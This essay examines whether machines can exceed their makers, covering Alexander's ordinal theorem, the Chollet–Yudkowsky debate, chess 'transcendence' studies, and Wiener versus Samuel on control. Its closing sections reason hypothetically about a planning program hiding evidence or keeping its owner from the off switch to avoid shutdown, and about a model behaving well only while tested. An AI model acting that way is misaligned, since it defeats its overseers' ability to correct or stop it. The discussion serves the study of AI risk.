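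A program that receives nothing from outside can work out what follows from its instructions, but it can't discover the height of a mountain that nobody told it about, except by luck. Facts like that have to come from the world, but they don't have to come from the programmer. A language model takes in more text than any person could read, and a system that runs experiments can obtain information that nobody had before.

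### A theorem about machines that make machines

The mathematical result closest to the ceiling claim concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, asks whether one AGI can create a more intelligent one. He concludes that, for idealised machines and one type of intelligence, it can't without outside help.

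Alexander measures intelligence with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes $\omega$, then $\omega + 1$, and much later $\omega^2$. Computer programs can name these ordinals. A program that prints nothing names 0, and a program that prints only names of ordinals names the smallest ordinal greater than all of those. For example, a program that prints only a name for 0 names 1, and a program that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names $\omega$. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal it can name, counting only programs that it knows to be genuine names. No single program can list all the names, so Alexander argues that reaching higher ordinals keeps requiring new ideas.

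Now suppose that a parent, X, creates a child, Y. Both are truthful, meaning that everything they know is true, and X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. The proof then takes four steps:

1. X writes a program P that prints every name Y would give if Y spent eternity listing them.
2. Because Y is truthful, P prints only genuine names, so P is a genuine name too.
3. By definition, P names the smallest ordinal greater than all of Y's, which is Y's intelligence.
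4. X knows all this, so X can name that ordinal, and X's intelligence must be greater still.

Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so a line of such machines, each created by the one before without help, must eventually end.

The proof requires the creator to know every logical consequence of what it knows. Turing had called it a fallacy to assume this of real minds. AI developers have a copy of every weight in their model, so in a literal sense they know its code, but they cannot deduce from it what the model will do, which is why they run tests. They don't know that the model is truthful either, since they know it sometimes gets things wrong. The model has also learned from text that its developers never read. By contrast, the agents in Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), the formal version of the theory, neither act nor observe. He likens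 them to a system left in an empty room with nothing to do but list theorems.

Alexander accepts that even when all the assumptions hold, the child may be faster than its parent and better at solving problems. He also notes that the theorem doesn't apply to two parents if each writes part of the child's code and keeps that part secret from the other, because neither knows the whole code. A single ancestor that could work out the child's code and truthfulness from the parents' would still outrank the child.

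The proof has little to do with creation. According to the 2019 paper, an agent that knows another's code and truthfulness is the more intelligent of the two, regardless of who created whom. A child that knew these things about its parent would therefore be more intelligent than the parent. An agent can also create its equal by printing a copy of itself. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because an idealised agent that knows its own code cannot also know that it is truthful. So the theorem limits which agents an ideal reasoner can fully vouch for, but not which agents it can create. Developers can do without a guarantee of truthfulness by checking results one at a time. For example, the computer check of the 3-SAT proof did not depend on Claude being truthful about anything else.

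### One brain or many

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued from history rather than mathematics. His 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" disputes the idea that an AI slightly smarter than people would design a smarter one, and that repeating this would produce AIs far smarter than people. He observed that billions of people had lived, yet no human brain had designed an intelligence greater than itself on its own. Marks quotes Chollet's conclusion that a single brain can't do this, and adds that a computer can't either.

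"Billions" makes this evidence sound stronger than it is. Hardly any of those people tried, and before the 1940s none had an electronic computer to try with. Nobody has built an airliner alone either, but we take that to mean the job is too big for one person, not that people can't build things that fly better than they do.

Chollet expected civilization as a whole to create superhuman AI, through countless people working with books, mathematics, computers and the knowledge of earlier generations. He denied that such an AI could then create a greater one by itself, any more than a single person can. He did not conclude that superhuman AI was impossible, though some people quote him as if he had.

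In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that Chollet needed a general premise that if civilization puts great effort into a problem and gets a certain distance, no single agent can get much further alone. Chess computers had already shown this to be false, as had AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, which passed the whole human tradition of Go after three days of self-play. No human could have reinvented that tradition alone and then beaten the masters, so we can infer little about the limits of machines from the limits of individual people. Yudkowsky asked why designing AI would be an exception, and why Chollet's reasoning would not also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees.

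In his other example, Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated on an online forum and were led by four strong players. Groups of people share their thoughts slowly, through speech and writing, and a thousand brains together are not equivalent to one brain that is a thousand times as good.

Yudkowsky's examples refute the general premise, but they don't show that designing AI is like playing Go. A game of Go is quick and has a clear winner, while testing a new AI design may take weeks on thousands of chips and give results that are hard to interpret. This is a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't set a limit on how capable AI can become. Chollet also thought science in general advanced at a steady rate because each gain creates new bottlenecks. Yudkowsky largely accepted that recent science had advanced steadily, but he blamed human institutions. The computer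 scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but thought science was accelerating because its results lead to better tools. For example, quantum physics helped people build computers, which now help them do physics.

Chollet's more recent criticism is aimed at one way of building AI, which is to train ever larger models on ever more data. Chollet (2025) says in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that this has stopped improving the models' ability to handle what is truly new. According to The Decoder, his laboratory, Ndea, instead wants to build systems that discover new abstractions as they solve problems, add them to a library and improve with experience. Chollet therefore seems to accept that a creation can outgrow what its makers put into it.

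In March 2026 Chollet's foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts AI systems into simple video games without instructions. In *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he told Fast Company Middle East that models know more than any person but are very poor at recombining their knowledge in new situations, so the games leave them "lost". That description was soon out of date. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7% in September, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in December with a special test setup. Chollet had said in advance that even a near-perfect score would not mean human-level ability, because each game takes only minutes to learn and people go on learning for decades. He may be right, but his point is about what these systems can do so far.

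### Learning from weaker players

A more practical version of the idea applies to language models. Developers first train them to predict what people have written, and it seems that an imitator can at best match the people it imitates.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They trained separate models on Lichess games in which neither player was rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model learned to continue the written record of a game one character at a time. It never saw a board, and nobody told it the rules or rewarded it for winning. The researchers then measured the models' strength in games against Stockfish at three levels.

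The first two models reached a rating of around 1500. Under the usual formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. The third model, which had learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them.

The gain depended on how the researchers chose moves from the model's predictions. The model gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how the program uses those probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move as often as the model predicts it, so a perfect imitator would make the players' blunders as often as they do. Its results would be an average of theirs, which can't be better than the best player's. Near 0, the program almost always picks the most likely move, which in effect takes a vote among the players. If they blunder in different ways, each blunder gets few votes and the sound move gets the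 most.

A majority vote can be more accurate than any individual voter. Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right two times in three. All three are right with probability $(2/3)^3 = 8/27$. Exactly two are right with probability $3 \times (2/3)^2 \times (1/3) = 12/27$. The majority is right 20 times in 27, or 74% of the time, against 67% for any one adviser. With 101 such advisers, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

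The votes help only if the advisers make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose, and they think this is why the third model failed. A player rated 1000 may play like someone rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not play like someone rated 2000 who makes random errors. They also warn that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions no human expert could devise.

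Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model can outperform the sources it learns from. They invented a set of fictional facts, created simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts but their errors were independent, a model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was usually the most common.

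A model can also benefit when people write mostly about what they know. Most people may share a mistaken belief about maritime law, but maritime lawyers write more about it than others do. In the experiments, the model came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

The hardest task was to combine facts known to different experts. For example, a question might ask where a song's writer was born, when one expert knew who wrote the song and another knew where that person was born. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. The mathematical results of 2026 do involve discovery, but the systems that produced them learned from rewards for correct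 answers as well as from imitation.

### When nobody can check the answer

Voting doesn't correct errors that the advisers share. If all three learned from the same faulty textbook and always agree, the majority is right 18 times in 27, the same as a single adviser. Voting makes things worse on a question that misleads most people. If each independent adviser is right only 9 times in 27, the majority is right only 7 times in 27.

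A model that imitated the medical books of 1800 would have recommended bleeding for fevers, because nearly all physicians did. Following the majority view in the books would not have corrected the error. In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis exposed it by counting what happened to patients. He compared those bled early in an illness with those bled later, and found that bleeding did much less good than people believed.

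Some fields provide such corrections more quickly and cheaply than others. Forecasters can check a weather forecast the next day, but a drug trial may take years, and many political decisions never get a clear test.

Suppose a human judge's opinion is the only test, 1 in 100 candidate answers is correct, and another 1 in 100 is wrong in a way that fools the judge. Keeping only the answers the judge approves raises the share of correct ones from 1% to 50%. Generating more candidates or asking the same judge again doesn't raise it further. Training a model on the judge's approval may lower it, if convincing mistakes are easier to produce than correct answers.

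This makes progress harder, but it doesn't limit machines to human ability. People can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have found, such as a proof they can follow but would never have thought of. In those cases, they can still select a machine that is better than they are. When people can't recognise a good answer, a machine might still improve by using skills it learned on problems whose answers can be checked, but its developers would have trouble telling whether it had improved or had only become more convincing.

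## Why is the idea used to dismiss AI risk, and does safety follow from it?

In December 1959, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a lecture about machines that learn. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The published version of the lecture, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), opens with a view he had met among the general public, that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People often took this to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who could intervene at any time to change what it was doing. Wiener wrote that many had therefore "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques" and rejected the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

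The reasoning Wiener described goes straight from the claim that a machine cannot originate anything to the claim that its makers can control it. The second claim does not follow from the first. The Morris worm contained only its author's instructions, and he still could not stop it. The inference is tempting because a machine that contains only its makers' instructions seems to contain nothing that could oppose them.

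Wiener thought people should reject the whole attitude. His evidence was that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs could beat the person who had programmed them, and so escaped their maker's "completely effective control". This stretches the word "control", since Samuel could still switch off his program even though it played better than he did. Wiener's better arguments did not depend on the machine being the better player.

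### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960 that "a machine is not a genie" (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's own or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion.

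Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers and had reason to reassure the public. But he seems to have been sincere, because he still held much the same view long after he left the company. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and his concern with the dangers of automation almost paranoid.

Samuel took this side even though his own program now beat him consistently, as Burck (1964) reports in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* Samuel explained that the program won without any information or technique beyond human knowledge. It had a perfect memory, made no slips, and could do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He expected the same to be true of a champion chess program. Instructing a machine to be intelligent, he said, seemed to require "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding"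 than the machine would simulate.

He had already called this a paradox in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), whose abstract describes AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In a passage he quoted again in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983), he predicted that machines would outperform people in most forms of mental activity. He suspected that existing computers could already do so if people were smart enough to write the programs. He therefore concluded that to make machines that appear smarter than man, "man himself must be smarter than the machine".

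Samuel therefore accepted that machines would outperform their makers, but held that they could not surpass them in understanding. This view has some merit, since a boxing trainer may understand boxing better than the champion he trains, but that understanding wouldn't help him much in a fight against the champion.

Samuel also expected people's understanding to keep them in control. He told Burck that programs would one day modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how, which would require people to understand more. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people, but thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. If people did get closer to building one, he expected that it would be by understanding thought better, and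 that their control would improve along with their understanding.

The article supports his doubts with an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But at those prices, its figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections per cell come to about $10.5 billion.

A bigger problem is that people can build a capable program without first understanding how it works. The developers of a modern neural network understand the procedure that trains it, but they can't work out most of what it has learned by inspecting its millions or billions of weights. AlphaZero's developers did not have to understand its chess before it could play. Even Samuel let his program find most of its own weights. Control may still keep pace with ability, but not for the reason Samuel gave.

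### Jack Ma in Shanghai

The best-known recent version of the idea comes from Jack Ma, a co-founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, in a debate with Elon Musk at a conference in Shanghai in August 2019. Reports of his words differ. In the transcript published with Boreham and Ding's *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, he says it is impossible for machines to control people, because people invented them and "humans can never create another animal that is smarter than humans". Caixin's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019) uses an edited Bloomberg version that has "another thing" instead of "another animal". CGTN (2019) paraphrases him as saying that computers can never surpass human intelligence because they are machines created by humans.

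Ma said "animal," but he was talking about machines, so the broader versions seem fair. He attributed the claim to "the science" without saying which science. He made all three claims in two sentences, arguing that people invented machines, so machines can't be smarter than people and therefore can't control them.

When Ma asked for an example of something smarter than its makers, Musk named the computers that had beaten the best human players at chess and Go. Ma replied that computers are clever but people are smart. He said cleverness is academic and comes from knowledge, while smartness comes from experience. He thought competing with a computer at Go was as stupid as racing a car on foot. He said he was sure machines would be "much more clever than human beings in the future".

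These replies leave little of the claim that a creation can never be smarter than its creator. If machines will be far better than people at everything Ma called clever, the claim can apply only to whatever he meant by "smart". He placed wisdom in the heart, which computers lack. That may be a good reason to value people, but a machine doesn't need a heart to plan better than a person. NDTV also quotes him as saying that he had never seen a computer invent a human being. That remark is about what computers can create, so it gives no reason to think that people can't create a smarter computer.

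People were basing human superiority on the heart instead of intelligence before Ma did. Hong (2004) argues in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that automation, intelligent computers and the threat of nuclear war led people in that decade to look for the essence of humanity in emotions and feelings instead of intelligence. Someone who makes this shift can keep believing that people are superior, whatever machines learn to do.

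This may be one reason the intuition persists. Another may be that it matches most people's experience of tools, which do nothing until someone uses them. The intuition is also convenient, because it lets people dismiss a risk without examining any particular machine. All of these explanations are conjecture. A poll asking whether AI will surpass humans would not measure the intuition, because people could also answer no if they just expected progress to be slow.

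### Arguments that only resemble it

Some people think AI will never threaten humanity for reasons unrelated to the intuition about creators. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is an ability of the brain and nervous system, which are too complex for anyone to model with the kind of mathematics a computer needs. They also argue that a machine cannot have a will, so it will never want to rule anyone.

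If the argument from complexity is right, it applies just as well to a computer that came together by accident. It also allows that people could breed or genetically engineer a creature smarter than themselves. So refuting the ceiling claim does not refute Landgrebe and Smith. The weak point in their argument is the step from "no computer can model the brain" to "no computer can match what the brain does". Chess programs don't model a grandmaster's brain, and the systems that solved open problems in 2026 don't model a mathematician's. The argument about will could be correct, but as Wiener's examples show, a machine can do great damage without a will.

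Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* argues from history, comparing today's warnings with Wiener's and observing that his prophecies did not come true. This is a fair reason to distrust confident forecasts, especially ones with dates. But most of Wiener's warnings were about what would happen if people gave machines control of important decisions, and computers controlled very little in the 1960s, so the history is weaker evidence about that risk.

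### Fast machines and literal machines

Wiener did not expect machines to become smarter than people soon. In his 1960 article, he thought there would be some level at which the brain was better "for a long time at least". In February 1964, an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked him whether machines might learn more than man. He answered, "Certainly not now and certainly not for a long time, if ever." Yet Wiener gave the warnings, while Samuel, who expected machines to outperform people at most mental work, offered reassurance.

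One of Wiener's reasons was speed. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but patients can't stand because they can't feel the position of their limbs. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch has no effective control without knowing in time that something is wrong.

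Wiener's other reason was that a machine may carry out a badly chosen order exactly. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt with a stock of unwanted bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. At 100,000 surplus bottles a day, the factory would have made about 18 million in that time. A factory ten times as fast would make as many in 18 days, so the owner would have a tenth of the time to notice the mistake.

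Wiener also feared that a machine trained on war games might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival, if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted. He concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

Everything Samuel said about machines is true of the bottle factory. It has no will, works without magic and does not malfunction. Its owner supplied its purpose, and each unwanted bottle serves what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, derived from that purpose. The origination claim therefore holds in Samuel's sense, but the factory still bankrupts its owner, so Samuel's premise, even if true, doesn't make the machine safe.

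A program can do serious damage without being smarter than its programmers. On 1 August 2012, an old piece of code at the American trading firm Knight Capital began sending orders to the stock market because the firm had installed new software incorrectly. The code sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

Low intelligence can even be the source of the danger. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. He worried that people might let computers make military and political decisions even though computers had shallow motives and could deal only with situations their programmers had anticipated. Making such decisions well requires doing the right thing when something unexpected happens.

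Even if no machine could ever be smarter than its maker, it would not follow that AI is safe. A machine exactly as smart as its maker could still run much faster and exist in a million copies. It also wouldn't need to be smarter than people to escape their control, since prisoners escape from guards who are just as clever as they are, and rebels of ordinary ability overthrow rulers. A criminal could also keep such a machine under perfect control and use it against other people. The limit would reduce some risks, because a machine with no more than human ability would have fewer ways to outwit people.

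### Can people control something smarter than they are?

Greater intelligence could make control harder. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", Wiener wrote, giving the example of a clever Greek slave who dominated a less intelligent Roman master. The comparison is weak because the slave had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Samuel could fairly reply that a machine has none.

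The bottle factory provides a better argument. Suppose its program can make plans, and predicts that the owner will shut the factory when he sees the pile of bottles. A closed factory makes no bottles, so if the program picks whichever plan leads to the most bottles, it will prefer plans that hide the pile or keep the owner away from the switch. It doesn't need to hate him or want to survive to do this. Keeping the factory open is another subsidiary intention, and the better the program is at planning, the more likely it is to succeed.

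However, this argument depends on details that people can change. The owner could tell the program to make only as many bottles as customers order, or to stop every Friday until he approves another week. He could also give it access only to the bottling machines. These precautions might fail, especially against a very capable planner, but superhuman ability does not guarantee that they will. Stockfish has played superhuman chess for many years, and anyone can stop it by closing the program. It is a narrow program, so we can infer little from it about a system that can write software and deceive people, but it shows that being better than people at something does not by itself make a machine hostile or uncontrollable.

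People also control experts whose work they couldn't do themselves. A company's directors can dismiss an engineer, and a client can get a second opinion on a lawyer's advice. Checking work is often easier than doing it, as with the computer-checked proofs of 2026. These controls work less well when nobody can judge the result, or when the second opinion comes from a system with the same faults as the first.

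Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that people could keep machines under control if they used them to extend their own powers. He said the danger was "intellectual laziness", meaning that people would leave decisions to the machine because they admired it too much or didn't want to decide for themselves. He wanted military computers to predict what would happen if someone pushed the nuclear button, and to tell people when not to push it.

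Burck thought such warnings depended on people taking the worst possible course. He pointed out that a company which handed its judgment over to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter competitors. Competition should discourage this in the case of bottles, since the owner bears the loss from his own mistake. But when a machine's decisions are usually better than the manager's, competition may encourage companies to hand over their judgment, because those that hand over the most will do best, at least until something goes badly wrong.

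Developers can also test a machine before anyone relies on it. Suppose a company trains a model to be honest and keep to its assigned tasks, then finds in testing before release that it does neither. The company's own training would have produced behaviour it did not want, so making something does not guarantee that it will do what its maker intended. But if the company then holds the model back, its control has worked. The tests would be less useful against a model that could recognise them and behave well until they were over, whether or not it was smarter than its testers.
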